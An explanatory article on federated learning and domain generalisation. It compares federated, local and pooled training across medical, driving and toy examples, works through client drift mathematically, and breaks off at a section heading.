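# Federated training and domain generalisation: why separate data silos can help, and how federated models compare with centrally trained ones

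## Federated training, domain generalisation and the baselines

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that stays with separate owners, such as hospitals, banks or phone users. Each owner trains a copy of the model on its own records and sends the updated copy, not the records, to a central server. The server averages the copies and sends the average back, and the cycle repeats. McMahan, Moore and colleagues at Google introduced the method in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (2016) for use on phones, whose photos and typed messages are often too private or too bulky to collect in a data centre.

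Domain generalisation is a different problem from federated training and has its own literature. A model usually performs best on data that resembles its training data, and its accuracy can fall sharply on data from a hospital, country or style of writing that was absent from the training data. Researchers look for training methods that limit this fall.

Federated training is relevant to domain generalisation because separate owners tend to have different data. Hospitals that train a model together have different scanners, laboratories and patients, and a model trained across all of them may work better at a new hospital. People make two claims for federated training, and these need different evidence. The modest claim is that federation makes it possible to train on data that nobody could have pooled, so the model learns from more hospitals than it otherwise would. The much stronger claim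 is that federated training produces a better model than ordinary training on the same data in one place.

### Domains and unseen domains

A domain is a source of data with its own distribution, such as one hospital, one camera or one genre of writing. An unseen domain is one that supplied no training data. Medical papers often call this an "external site".

Hospitals stain microscope slides slightly differently, digitise them on different scanners and serve different patients, so a model trained to spot tumour tissue in slides from some hospitals may do worse on slides from others. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020), a collection of test sets for this kind of problem, includes lymph node slides from five hospitals, cut into small square patches. Three hospitals supplied the training data, about 302,000 patches from 30 slides. A fourth was used for tuning and the fifth for the final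 test. The model correctly classified 93.2% of patches from the training hospitals and 70.3% of patches from the fifth.

To check whether the fifth hospital's slides were simply harder, Koh and colleagues moved one of its ten slides into the training set and tested on the other nine. Accuracy on those nine rose from 71.0% to 82.9%, so a good part of the loss came from unfamiliarity. Newer models still have this problem. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) reports that PathoROB, an evaluation of 20 large pathology models across 34 medical centres, found persistent sensitivity to non-biological variation.

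In symbols, a domain $d$ is a probability distribution $P_d$ over pairs $(x, y)$, here a patch and its correct label. Write $w$ for the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) and $\ell(w; x, y)$ for its loss, or error, on one example. The expected loss on domain $d$ is

$$L_d(w) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P_d}\,[\ell(w; x, y)].$$

Bai, Bagchi and Inouye (2023), in *Benchmarking Algorithms for Federated Domain Generalization*, give the goal in two versions. With $\mathcal{T}$ for the set of test domains, none of which appears in training, the aim is to find weights that achieve

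$$\min_w \frac{1}{|\mathcal{T}|}\sum_{d\in\mathcal{T}} L_d(w) \qquad\text{or}\qquad \min_w \max_{d\in\mathcal{T}} L_d(w).$$

The left-hand version is the average loss over unseen domains, and the right-hand one is the loss on the worst of them. The two can differ a lot. In *FedUDG* (2026), a study of federated training in which some sites have no labels, one method averaged 78.3% over six image domains but scored 93.9% on real photographs and only 50.6% on infographics. A company that sells a model to many hospitals may care about the average, but the worst-case loss matters more to patients at the hospital where the model performs worst.

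No training method can minimise either quantity directly, since it has no data from $\mathcal{T}$. (With unlabelled data from the test domain, the problem becomes domain adaptation, which is easier.) Every method therefore assumes that something stays the same between the training domains and the new one. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz point out in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (2020) that nobody can test this assumption in advance. The simplest approach is empirical risk minimisation (ERM), which minimises the average loss over all training examples and ignores which domain they came from.

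### One round of federated averaging

The standard federated algorithm is federated averaging, or FedAvg. Let there be $K$ sites (the literature also says clients or silos), where site $k$ holds $n_k$ examples and $n$ is the total. Site $k$'s own average loss is $F_k(w)$. FedAvg aims to minimise the size-weighted sum

$$f(w) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{n_k}{n} F_k(w).$$

Each $F_k$ is an average over $n_k$ examples, so weighting it by $n_k/n$ makes $f$ the average loss over all $n$ examples. ERM minimises the same function on the pooled data. FedAvg differs from pooled ERM in how it minimises that function, and neither method's objective contains a term for an unseen hospital.

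A round, in the case where every site takes part, goes as follows.

1. The server sends the current weights $w_t$ to all sites.
2. Each site starts from $w^k = w_t$ and takes a number of local steps. A local step picks a small batch $b$ of the site's examples and moves the weights a little way downhill on their loss, $w^k \leftarrow w^k - \eta\nabla\ell(w^k; b)$, where $\eta$ is the step size.
3. Each site sends its final weights $w^k_{t+1}$ to the server.
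4. The server forms the weighted average $w_{t+1} = \sum_k \frac{n_k}{n} w^k_{t+1}$, and the next round begins.

Site $k$ takes $E\,n_k/B$ local steps per round when it makes $E$ passes over its data in batches of size $B$. With one pass and batches of 32, a hospital with 100,000 patches takes 3,125 steps. If its two partners hold 50,000 patches each, each partner takes about half as many steps, and the average gives the three models weights of one half, one quarter and one quarter.

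McMahan and colleagues arrived at this procedure from a simpler one, and the simpler one shows where federated and pooled training part company. Let every site take exactly one local step, using its whole data set as the batch. Site $k$ then returns $w_t - \eta\nabla F_k(w_t)$, and the server's average is

$$w_{t+1} = \sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}\bigl(w_t - \eta\nabla F_k(w_t)\bigr) = w_t - \eta\sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}\nabla F_k(w_t) = w_t - \eta\nabla f(w_t).$$

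The middle step works because the weights $n_k/n$ add up to one. The right-hand side is an ordinary gradient step on the pooled loss. In this special case, federation changes only where the arithmetic happens. It produces the same model as pooled training, so federation doesn't change performance on any hospital, seen or unseen.

The equality holds only if every site takes part, the loss is a plain average over examples, the step size is the same everywhere, each site's weight is proportional to its size and, most importantly, each site takes a single local step. On a second step, site $k$ computes its gradient at $w_t - \eta\nabla F_k(w_t)$, a point that depends only on its own data, whereas pooled training would compute every gradient at the shared point $w_t - \eta\nabla f(w_t)$. *A New Theoretical Perspective on Data Heterogeneity in Federated Optimization* (2024) notes that the local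 gradients come from each site's own distribution rather than the global one. The resulting movement of local models towards their own optima is called client drift. So if FedAvg generalises better than pooled training on identical data, the cause must be a departure from at least one of these conditions.

### Three comparisons that often run together

"Federated training improved generalisation" can mean three things, depending on what the federated model was up against.

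The easiest baseline to beat is a local model, which one site trains on its own data. In *MERGE*, a study of COVID-19 and Alzheimer's disease classification, Casella, Riviera and colleagues (2023) trained a local model for each of six hospitals in the COVID-19 data, alongside a centralised and a federated model. Accuracy dropped significantly when they tested a local model on another hospital's patients. A federated model trains on more data, and more varied data, than a local one, so beating it is little evidence for federation as a training method. This is still the comparison that matters to a hospital that can't pool its data and is deciding whether to join a federation. But testing hospital A's local model and the federated model on hospital B's patients is not a fair comparison of domain generalisation, because B is an unseen domain for the local model, while the federated model has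 usually trained on B's data. Both need to be tested on a hospital whose data neither has trained on.

A pooled baseline is a harder test. One party trains a model with ERM on the combined data of all sites, so the amount and variety of data should be equal and only the training should differ. Casella and colleagues report image-only accuracies of 0.855 for federated and 0.777 for centralised training on the Alzheimer's data, but 0.558 for federated and 0.731 for centralised training on the COVID-19 data. However, the centralised runs set aside 10% of the data for validation and tested on another 10%, while the federated runs had no validation set and tested on 20%. Both kinds of model were also tested on patients from institutions that had taken part in training. The figures are therefore weak evidence that federation itself helps on unseen domains.

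The third baseline is a centralised method built for domain generalisation. Such methods train on the pooled data and use the domain labels, which ERM ignores. CORAL, for example, penalises a model when the statistics of its internal features differ between hospitals, and Group DRO focuses on whichever training hospital has the highest loss. *FedSDAF* (2025) includes centralised methods of this kind among its 14 baselines. *FedDAPL* (2025) compares its federated method with pooled ERM and with DANN, a centralised method that trains the features so that a second network cannot tell the domains apart.

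The specialised methods are mostly not much harder to beat than pooled ERM. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz compared ERM with eight of them under equal conditions on seven image datasets, training 45,900 networks in all, and none of the eight beat pooled ERM's average score by more than one point. On the tumour slides, Koh and colleagues got 59.5% from CORAL and 68.4% from Group DRO at the fifth hospital, against 70.3% from ERM. Pooled ERM is therefore a serious baseline, and beating only a badly tuned version of it is very little evidence in favour of a federated method.

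The specialised methods are hard to use in a federation because most of them work by comparing domains with each other. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) explain in their survey, *Federated Domain Generalization*, that it is difficult to find features that hold across domains without access to those domains at the same time, and in a federation each site has access only to its own data. A penalty on differences between hospitals, for example, can't be computed within a single hospital. Bai and colleagues note that when each site holds one domain, the centralised methods they adapted for their benchmark reduce to the plain federated baseline.

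### Testing on a domain the model has not seen

The standard test is leave-one-domain-out testing. Researchers train a model on all the domains except one, then measure its accuracy on the one left out. They repeat this for each domain and average the scores. PACS, a common data set for this test, has four domains (photographs, art paintings, cartoons and sketches), so a full test means training at least four models.

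Researchers rotate the test domain because accuracy on one unseen domain is a poor guide to accuracy on another. In the tumour example, the same ERM models scored 84.9% at the fourth hospital and 70.3% at the fifth, so testing only at the fourth would have made them seem to generalise better than they did. Part of the gap arose because Koh and colleagues stopped training when accuracy at the fourth hospital peaked, and part because they had picked the fifth as the most visually distinctive of the five.

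There is a second choice to make, and it is easier to overlook. Training a network involves settings such as the step size and the moment to stop, and researchers choose them by trying several values and keeping the one that does best on validation data. Ordinarily the validation data resembles the test data. Here it can't, since the test domain is off limits. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz compare three ways out:

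- Set aside part of each training domain, and keep the settings that do best on those parts together. This assumes that the new domain will look much like the old ones.
- Hold out each training domain in turn, and keep the settings that do best on the held-out ones. This treats the domains as random draws from some wider population of domains.
- Use validation data from the test domain itself. They call this the oracle, and they do not regard it as a valid way to benchmark.

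Plain ERM averaged 67.0% over the seven data sets with the first rule, 63.8% with the second and 68.9% with the oracle. Most of that spread comes from Colored MNIST, an artificial set of digits in which colour is a misleading clue to the label. Without it, the averages are 69.5%, 68.7% and 70.7%. This two-point spread is still larger than any specialised method's gain over ERM, which was at most one point.

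The effect is larger on the tumour slides. With settings chosen using data from the three training hospitals, the model scored 65.8% at the fifth hospital. With settings chosen using data from the fourth, it scored 70.3%, even though accuracy at the training hospitals fell from 98.7% to 93.2%. Individual runs varied by five or six points in either case, so the size of the gain is uncertain, but it is large enough to matter. If a federated model's best round is picked using an extra hospital and the pooled baseline is tuned using only the training hospitals, the federated model may score several points higher even if federation itself doesn't help.

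Recent papers choose their validation data in different ways. *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) reserves 20% of each training domain for validation and uses no test-domain data for any choice. FedUDG also takes its validation data from the training sites that have labels. Bai and colleagues hold out whole domains. Either approach is defensible if both sides of a comparison use it, but holding out a whole hospital leaves one fewer to train on, which is a large loss in a small federation.

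### What a holder of the pooled data could do

Suppose one party holds all the hospitals' data and knows which hospital each record came from. It can sort the records into $K$ folders, one per hospital, start $K$ copies of the model, train each copy for its local steps on one folder, average the weights and repeat. If it uses the same starting weights and random choices as the real federation, it gets the same model, apart from rounding. Researchers routinely simulate federated training this way. For example, *pfl-research* (2024) is a software framework that distributes users' data sets to ordinary computing workers and combines the results as a federated server would.

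Anyone who holds the pooled data can learn whatever a federation can learn from the same data, because they can use the same training procedure. McMahan and colleagues make a related point about privacy, that a site's update can never contain more information than the raw data behind it. If a federated model beats a pooled baseline on equal data, it does so because its training procedure made better use of that data, not because it had extra information.

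The argument above implies that a federated model can do no better than the best procedure that anyone could run on the pooled data. Pooled ERM and centralised DANN are only two of those procedures, so a federated model can beat either. *FedCKA* (2026), on object detection for self-driving cars in five driving domains, nonetheless treats centralised training as the expected upper bound for the federated system, and FedDAPL gives centralised DANN a similar role.

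In *Med-MMFL* (2026), a healthcare benchmark, federated algorithms beat pooled training in some scenarios, though the two mostly came within 1 to 1.5% of each other and pooled training was nearly 7% ahead on one set of chest X-rays. *Med-MMFL* suggests that the varied local updates act as mild noise, which steers the model towards flat minima, regions where small changes to the weights barely alter the loss. This is a hypothesis that the comparison alone cannot confirm, but it is at least the right kind of explanation, because it concerns how the model trains and not what data it had.

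DiLoCo is a method for training language models in which several copies of a model train separately for many steps before a server combines them. *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (2025) reports that DiLoCo with a single copy, and therefore no separate sites, generalised better than standard training. The only part of the federated procedure left in that case is a periodic outer update to the weights, and this was enough for a gain. The gain was on held-out text, not specifically on unseen domains.

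The argument holds only if the pooled data keeps its site labels. *Improved Modelling of Federated Datasets using Mixtures-of-Dirichlet-Multinomials* (2024) tested what happens without them. It gave a server the same data as the real clients, but no record of which client each item came from, and had the server divide the data into artificial clients. On CIFAR10, a set of small photographs, federated training performed almost the same on the artificial clients as on the real ones. On FEMNIST, a set of handwritten characters, a clear gap remained. Hospitals that pool their slides will normally know where each slide came from, but a data set scraped from the web may not have such labels.

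Whoever has the labels can also shuffle all the slides at random among $K$ artificial hospitals of the original sizes, then run FedAvg with everything else unchanged. A real federation could not run this experiment. If the advantage over pooled ERM remains, local steps and averaging were enough to produce it. If it disappears, it depended on each copy of the model training on one real hospital at a time.

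## How separate sites add domain variation

Anyone who holds the pooled data can copy what a federation does with it, but often nobody does. In those cases, the argument for federation is that it gives access to more sites, and more varied ones.

### Why the data stays apart

In *Federated learning enables big data for rare cancer boundary detection*, Pati, Baid and colleagues (2022) list obstacles to pooling medical data: privacy, ownership, intellectual property, limited network and storage capacity, and laws that differ between countries, such as HIPAA in the United States and GDPR in the European Union. They study glioblastoma, a brain tumour so rare (about 3 in 100,000 people) that no single hospital sees enough patients to build a large and varied data set. Spain's data protection agency (AEPD) says in *The Agency and the European Supervisor analyse the benefits and challenges* (2025),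 a notice about a joint report with its EU counterpart, that training without centralising the data strengthens data protection in fields such as health.

Companies also have commercial reasons to keep data to themselves. The review *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery* describes MELLODDY, a project in which ten drug companies trained a joint model on more than 2.6 billion confidential measurements. All ten saw modest improvements over the models they had built alone. *Pharma Learns to Share as Their AI Demands More Data* reports that Eli Lilly lets other companies use some of its machine-learning tools and in return trains the models on their data.

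Sometimes the only obstacle to pooling the data is its size. In *FedCKA*, the study of object detection for self-driving cars, five sites held about 292 GB of camera and laser data, while 40 rounds of FedAvg required 25 GB of uploads.

If a hospital can't pool its data, the alternative to federated training is to train a model on its own records or on whatever data a few other hospitals have made public.

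### Sites as draws from a population

Training on more sites helps at a new site only if what the model learns from the training sites also applies there. In *What Do We Mean by Generalization in Federated Learning?*, Yuan, Morningstar and colleagues (2021) formalise this by treating each site as a random draw from a distribution over sites, called a meta-distribution. Each hospital $d$ drawn from the meta-distribution $\mathcal{Q}$ has a data distribution $P_d$, and each patient at that hospital is an example drawn from $P_d$.

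A model trained at $D$ sites can then disappoint in two ways. It may do worse on new patients at the training hospitals than on the patients it trained on, which Yuan and colleagues call the out-of-sample gap. It may also do worse at other hospitals than on new patients at the training hospitals. This is the participation gap:

$$\text{participation gap} = \mathbb{E}_{d\sim\mathcal{Q}}\,[L_d(w)] - \frac{1}{D}\sum_{i=1}^{D} L_{d_i}(w).$$

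If all sites have the same data distribution, the participation gap is zero. To estimate the gap, Yuan and colleagues held out some sites entirely and some examples at each remaining site, then measured the difference in accuracy between the two held-out sets.

They found a gap in all six of their tasks, ranging from 0.3 percentage points on two text tasks to 3.0 points on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. These gaps are small, probably because most of the "sites" were individual people, such as the writers of handwritten characters, and the federation had many of them. The drop between hospitals can be much larger, such as the fall from 93.2% to 70.3% on the tumour slides. The gap also appeared with pooled training on the same six tasks, where it ranged from 0.4 to 4.3 points.

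Yuan and colleagues then varied the number of participating sites. Accuracy at the non-participating sites rose steadily as more sites joined, but the total amount of data rose too. In a second experiment, on handwritten digits, they kept the total fixed while varying the number of writers, from 5% of the writers supplying 128 examples each to 80% supplying 8 each. The models trained on more writers did better on new writers. This is good evidence for the access argument, because only the variety of the data changed.

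The kind of variation between sites matters. Many simulated federations divide a data set by label, so that each artificial site gets its own mix of classes. When Yuan and colleagues did this with handwritten digits, the participation gap almost vanished, even though the label mixes differed more than they do between real writers. New writers had been hard for the model because their handwriting differed, and each artificial site had examples from many writers. Results from federations split by label are therefore poor evidence of how a model will perform at unseen hospitals.

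A theoretical result points the same way. Wang, Long and Mao (2025), in *Generalization in Federated Learning*, derive upper bounds on the sum of the two gaps. For a loss between 0 and 1 and training with formal privacy guarantees, their bound is of order

$$\sqrt{\frac{\varepsilon'}{D}} + \frac{1}{D}\sum_{i=1}^{D}\sqrt{\frac{\varepsilon_i}{n}},$$

where $n$ is the number of examples per site, and smaller values of $\varepsilon'$ and $\varepsilon_i$ mean stricter guarantees for the whole procedure and for site $i$. The second term bounds the out-of-sample gap and shrinks as each site collects more cases. The first bounds the participation gap, and with the privacy level fixed, only more sites can shrink it. An upper bound doesn't prove that the real gap behaves like this, but a simple example shows why it might.

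### A worked example

Suppose researchers want to estimate the average level of some blood marker across all hospitals. Hospital $d$ has mean $\mu + b_d$, where $\mu$ is the overall average and the deviations $b_d$ have variance 0.04. Patients within a hospital vary around its mean with variance 1, so the differences between hospitals are small compared with those between patients.

The sample average of $n$ patients at one hospital has variance $0.04 + 1/n$ around $\mu$. The first part comes from the choice of hospital and the second from the choice of patients. Averaging over $D$ independently drawn hospitals divides both parts by $D$:

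$$\text{variance of the estimated mean} = \frac{0.04}{D} + \frac{1}{Dn}.$$

The table compares three ways of collecting data from 50,000 patients. The last two columns give the expected squared error when the researchers' estimate is used to predict the mean of a new hospital and of a participating hospital.

| Hospitals × patients each | Variance of estimated mean | Error at a new hospital | Error at a participating hospital |
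|---|---|---|---|
| 1 × 50,000 | 0.0400 | 0.0800 | 0.0000 |
| 5 × 10,000 | 0.0080 | 0.0480 | 0.0320 |
| 50 × 1,000 | 0.0008 | 0.0408 | 0.0392 |

The patient term, $1/(Dn)$, is 0.00002 in every row, so almost all the variance comes from the choice of hospitals. With data from one hospital, the researchers can estimate that hospital's mean almost perfectly, but they still don't know how far it lies from the rest, however many more patients they add from the same hospital.

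Each added hospital helps less than the last because the hospital term falls as $1/D$. Going from one hospital to five removes 0.0320 of the variance, the next 45 remove 0.0072, and any number beyond that can remove at most another 0.0008. The new hospital also has its own deviation, with variance 0.04, which a model cannot learn from other hospitals' data. The error there is therefore $0.04(1 + 1/D) + 1/(Dn)$, which never falls below 0.04.

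At a participating hospital the error is $0.04(1 - 1/D) + 1/(Dn)$, which rises as more hospitals join, because the shared average moves away from any one hospital's mean. The participation gap, the difference between the two errors, is $0.08/D$. A hospital that only wants to estimate its own mean may therefore do better using only its own data. If all hospitals are the same size, it does better once each has more than 25 patients, because the variance of its own average is then below 0.04.

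Unlike an average, a neural network can give different answers for different hospitals if their images differ visibly, and it needs far more than 25 cases to learn anything useful. But the example suggests two predictions to check against real federations. Joining a federation should improve a model most at hospitals outside it, and large participants should gain little on their own patients.

### Gains at hospitals outside the federation

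In *Enhancing domain generalization in the AI-based analysis of chest radiographs*, Tayebi Arasteh, Kuhl and colleagues (2023) tested the first prediction on about 610,000 chest radiographs from five institutions, three in the United States and one each in Spain and Vietnam. They trained models to identify six findings, such as pneumonia and fluid around the lungs, as well as images with no abnormality. They scored the models by AUROC, the chance that a model ranks a random image with the finding above a random image without it. Guessing gives 50% and a perfect ranking gives 100%.

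One comparison held the amount of data equal. The federated model trained on 15,000 images from each of four institutions, and the researchers tested it on the fifth. Its local rivals trained on 60,000 images from a single institution. (The Vietnamese data set had only 15,000 training images, so the table leaves out the local model trained on it.) These are the results for ResNet50, a standard image network:

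| Unseen institution | Federated model | Local models, lowest to highest |
|---|---|---|
| VinDr-CXR (Vietnam) | 87.0 | 84.6–86.9 |
| ChestX-ray14 (US) | 73.9 | 70.7–74.0 |
| CheXpert (US) | 74.5 | 73.0–76.5 |
| MIMIC-CXR (US) | 76.6 | 74.5–76.9 |
| PadChest (Spain) | 82.8 | 80.4–82.4 |

With the first type of network, the federated model beat most of the local models but never significantly beat the best one, and on CheXpert and MIMIC-CXR the best local model was significantly better. With the second type, a vision transformer, the federated model significantly beat every local model at two institutions and was significantly worse than the best one at two others.

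The best local model for CheXpert was trained on MIMIC-CXR, and the best for MIMIC-CXR was trained on CheXpert. Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues point out that the same software had labelled both data sets from radiologists' reports. One source that resembles the new hospital can evidently help more than four varied ones, but a hospital rarely knows in advance which source that will be. On ChestX-ray14, the model trained only on CheXpert scored 3.3 points higher than the one trained only on PadChest, and the federated model came within 0.1 points of the CheXpert model without anyone having to choose a source.

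Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues also ran the comparison with every available training image. The federated model then significantly beat the local models at all five unseen institutions, with both types of network. But its training data was much larger as well as more varied. When the Vietnamese images were the test set, it trained on 473,513 radiographs, against at most 170,153 for a local model. The comparison fairly reflects what a hospital gains by joining, but it can't show how much of the gain comes from more varied data and how much from more data.

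The federation was simulated on one institution's computers, with data sets that researchers can already obtain. Pati and colleagues ran a real one, in which the scans stayed at the hospitals. Their study included 71 sites on six continents and 6,314 patients. Of these, 16 sites and 231 patients came from a public data set, and six sites with 590 patients were kept out of training as unseen domains. The other 49 sites trained the model together. The model learned to outline three regions of a glioblastoma on MRI scans and was scored with the Dice coefficient, which measures the overlap between two outlines and equals 1 when they coincide.

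At the unseen sites, the final model's Dice scores for the three regions were 15%, 27% and 16% higher than the starting model's. The starting model had trained only on the 231 public cases, while the final model had trained on roughly 25 times as much data. The comparison is a good way to judge the benefit of access to more data, because a model built on public data was a realistic alternative, but it is not evidence that federated training is itself a better way to train.

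The study's results also suggest diminishing returns. An intermediate model was trained on 2,471 cases from 35 sites. The final model was trained on more than twice as many cases, yet it did not score significantly higher on 154 scans from unseen sites. This is consistent with the worked example, but it may also be because the intermediate model had little room to improve. Pati and colleagues note that it already differed from the reference outlines by no more than experts differ from each other.

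In another comparison, the four largest sites each continued training the public model on their own data, and the researchers combined the four models' predictions. This ensemble did not perform significantly worse than the final federated model. All four models had started from the public one, so they already reflected some of the variety across its 16 sites, and a test on 154 scans could miss a modest difference. Still, the result leaves open how much the 49-site federation added beyond its four largest sites.

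### Gains at participating sites

The chest radiograph results support the second prediction, that large participants gain little on their own patients. With ResNet50 and all the data, federation raised the average AUROC on VinDr-CXR, the smallest data set, from 88.7% to 94.4%. It raised AUROC by 2.3 points on ChestX-ray14 and 1.0 on PadChest, but not at all on CheXpert and MIMIC-CXR, the two largest. With the vision transformer, AUROC on MIMIC-CXR fell by 0.6 points, a statistically significant drop.

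Burkhart, Solo and colleagues (2026), in *Federated generative event models for tokenized electronic health records*, estimated how much data a health system needs before its own model can compete with a federated one. They used 122,251 intensive-care stays from three US health systems to predict 12 outcomes, such as death or the need for a ventilator. Local models became competitive after about 3,000 training examples, though this number varied between systems and measures. When each local model used all of its system's data, FedAvg matched the local model at one system and was slightly worse at the other two, by up to 1.4 points of AUROC.

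The result was reversed when there was very little local data. A federated model trained at the other two health systems generally beat the third system's own model, even though the third had not helped to train the shared network. The third system's records did help to fit a simple classifier on top of that network, so it was not a wholly unseen domain. Federation has most to offer a new hospital with few records.

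FedCKA, the self-driving study, shows a similar difference between sites with a lot of data and sites with little. Each of its five sites had its own driving conditions. Each site also kept its own version of some network layers, namely those whose responses differed most from the shared model's after local training. On the benchmark's detection score, which runs from 0 to 1, the site with 265 scenes of clear Boston days scored 0.64 when trained alone and 0.65 in the federation. The site with 13 scenes of rainy Singapore nights rose from 0.08 to 0.50, but that figure is very noisy because there were only three test scenes.

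FedCKA also tested every site's model on every other site's conditions. The model trained alone on clear Boston days fell to 0.15 on rainy Singapore nights. Averaged over all 20 such pairings, the locally trained models scored 0.27 and the FedCKA models 0.51. However, each test condition belonged to a site that had helped to train the federated models, so these results don't show how the models perform on unseen domains. The same limitation applies to *Federated Learning for Predicting Major Postoperative Complications*, which trained its federated model on data from both of the surgical centres it studied. For prolonged intensive-care stays, each centre's own model had an AUROC of 89% or 90% on its own patients and 79% or 82% on the other centre's, while the federated model reached 90% and 87% at the two centres. *Federated modular clinical decision support networks for collaborative learning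 in resource-limited settings* provides firmer evidence, because its federated models also beat local ones at outside clinics.

Plain FedAvg did badly on the driving data. It scored 0.36 on rainy Boston days, even though one of its sites had supplied that kind of data. The local model trained only on clear Boston days scored 0.60. Access to more domains helps only if the training procedure can combine them, and FedAvg couldn't on this task.

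### When another site adds little or does harm

The worked example assumed that the hospitals were independent draws. Hospitals in one region may share scanners, protocols and a patient population, so their deviations $b_d$ tend to point the same way. If every pair of training hospitals has correlation $\rho$, the variance of the estimated mean becomes

$$0.04\left(\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{D}\right) + \frac{1}{Dn}.$$

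With $\rho = 0.5$, five hospitals give 0.0240 and fifty give 0.0204. The extra 45 hospitals improve the result by only 15%, and it is still about 25 times worse than with fifty independent hospitals. The number of sites is therefore a poor measure of how much variety a federation has.

*Deep Learning-Based Diffusion MRI Tractography* (2025) provides a small comparison using real brain scans. It trains a model to trace nerve-fibre pathways on 20 people from one site or 20 people from six. On the other five sites, the Dice score was 63.1% with one training site and 64.9% with six. The six-site model had a similar lead of 1.7 points at the first site, so there is little sign that the extra sites helped specifically with unfamiliar scanners.

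Federation members also aren't a random sample of hospitals, because joining requires staff, computers and permission. The four largest contributors to the brain-tumour model were all comprehensive cancer centres with laboratories that specialise in brain-tumour research. A small rural hospital may fall well outside the population that such sites represent. If so, a small participation gap measured within the federation would underestimate the gap at that hospital.

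Adding data from a very different site can make a model worse. In *When More is Less*, Compton, Zhang and colleagues (2023) trained some chest X-ray models on one hospital's data and others on that data plus a second hospital's, then tested them all on patients from both hospitals. They split the test patients into four groups, with and without the disease at each hospital, and scored each model by its accuracy on the group where it did worst. Adding the second hospital's data lowered this score in 43% of 108 settings, even though that hospital's patients were part of the test. When the researchers kept the amount of training data equal, the share rose to 51%.

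The likely cause is that the model learns to predict pneumonia from traces that each hospital leaves in its X-rays. In these data sets, pneumonia appears in 6.8% of the images from one hospital and 1.3% of those from another, so a model trained on both can use the traces as a shortcut. It then tends to miss real cases at the hospital where pneumonia is rare. In 37 of the 47 settings where performance fell, accuracy rose for the groups where this shortcut gives the right answer and fell for the groups where it gives the wrong one. *The Data Addition Dilemma* (2024) describes similar uncertainty with hospital records, where adding data from any of 11 other hospitals did not guarantee a better model for the original one.

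Compton and colleagues' experiment shows that training on more data from more hospitals can make a model worse for some patients, and an average score may hide this. They trained on pooled data, so their experiment doesn't show whether a federation would learn the same shortcut.

### The same sites with pooled data

Of these studies, only *Federated modular clinical decision support networks for collaborative learning in resource-limited settings* reports federated training beating pooled training at unseen sites, and both of its federated models did so at outside clinics. Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues had no pooled baseline. Neither did Pati and colleagues, who relied on earlier simulations of the same task in which federated and pooled training performed almost equally.

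In the other studies with a pooled baseline, pooled training mostly did better than federated training. On Yuan and colleagues' six tasks, it matched federated training at the non-participating sites on one task and beat it on the other five, by up to 3.3 points. On the driving data, the pooled model averaged 0.66, against 0.63 for FedCKA and 0.37 for FedAvg, so the five sites' data was usable, but FedAvg lost much of the data's value. In the intensive-care study, pooled training was 1.1 to 2.4 points of AUROC ahead of FedAvg. But the pooled model there beat the full local models by only 1.3 points on average, so even a federated model that matched it would have improved little on what the three health systems could train alone.

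## How several local steps at each site change the model

With one full-batch local step per round, FedAvg is gradient descent on the pooled loss. Real federations usually take many more steps per round to reduce communication, since the sites must upload the whole model each time it is averaged. The extra steps also change the model that training converges to. That model can perform better or worse on an unseen domain than one trained on the pooled data.

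### Two sites with different optima

Suppose the model has a single weight $w$, and two sites of equal size have the losses

$$F_A(w) = \tfrac{9}{2}w^2 \qquad\text{and}\qquad F_B(w) = \tfrac{1}{2}(w-1)^2.$$

Site A's loss is lowest at $w=0$ and site B's at $w=1$. Their curvatures (second derivatives) are 9 and 1, so the same error in $w$ raises A's loss nine times as much as B's. The gradient of the pooled loss is $\frac{1}{2}[9w + (w-1)]$, which is zero at $w=0.1$, so pooled training ends close to A's optimum.

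Now let each site take $s$ local steps of size 0.1 per round. Each step multiplies a site's distance from its own optimum by $1 - 0.1\times\text{curvature}$, which is 0.1 at A and 0.9 at B. Starting from $w$, A's copy ends the round at $0.1^s w$ and B's at $1 - 0.9^s(1-w)$. Training settles at the fixed point, the value of $w$ that averaging the two copies leaves unchanged:

$$w = \tfrac{1}{2}\bigl[0.1^s w + 1 - 0.9^s(1-w)\bigr] \quad\Longrightarrow\quad w = \frac{1-0.9^s}{(1-0.1^s)+(1-0.9^s)}.$$

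The table gives the fixed point, the pooled loss there, and the loss on two unseen domains. Both domains have curvature 1, with optima at 0.5 and 0.

| Local steps per round | Fixed point | Pooled training loss | Unseen domain, optimum 0.5 | Unseen domain, optimum 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.225 | 0.080 | 0.005 |
| 2 | 0.16 | 0.234 | 0.057 | 0.013 |
| 5 | 0.29 | 0.316 | 0.022 | 0.042 |
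| 10 | 0.39 | 0.442 | 0.006 | 0.078 |
| Unlimited | 0.50 | 0.625 | 0.000 | 0.125 |

With one local step, A covers 90% of the distance to its optimum and B covers 10%, so A has nine times as much influence as B on the shared model. With ten steps, A covers practically the whole distance and B covers 65%. In the limit of many steps, each site reaches its own optimum in every round, and the server averages 0 and 1.

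This is the simplest form of client drift. At the ten-step fixed point, A's copy moves from 0.39 to 0 in every round and B's copy moves to 0.79, and averaging returns the model to 0.39. The pooled loss still decreases towards 0.1, but more rounds won't move the model there. Reducing the step size to 0.001 brings the ten-step fixed point to 0.103, because neither copy moves far before the next averaging. Pooled training on mixed batches can take any number of steps without this shift, since each step follows the pooled gradient on average.

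Going from one local step to ten cuts the loss from 0.080 to 0.006 on the domain with its optimum at 0.5, but raises it from 0.005 to 0.078 on the domain with its optimum at 0. The extra steps help domains whose optimum is above about 0.25, which is halfway between the two fixed points, and hurt those whose optimum is below it. Nothing in the training data indicates whether a new domain's optimum will be above or below that value.

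If a new hospital is equally likely to resemble A or B, including in the curvature of its loss, its expected loss equals the pooled loss, and no weight does better than 0.10. So extra local steps can improve on the pooled optimum only if the pooled loss is a poor predictor of loss in new domains, for example because A's high curvature is specific to that hospital.

### Less weight on sharp curvature

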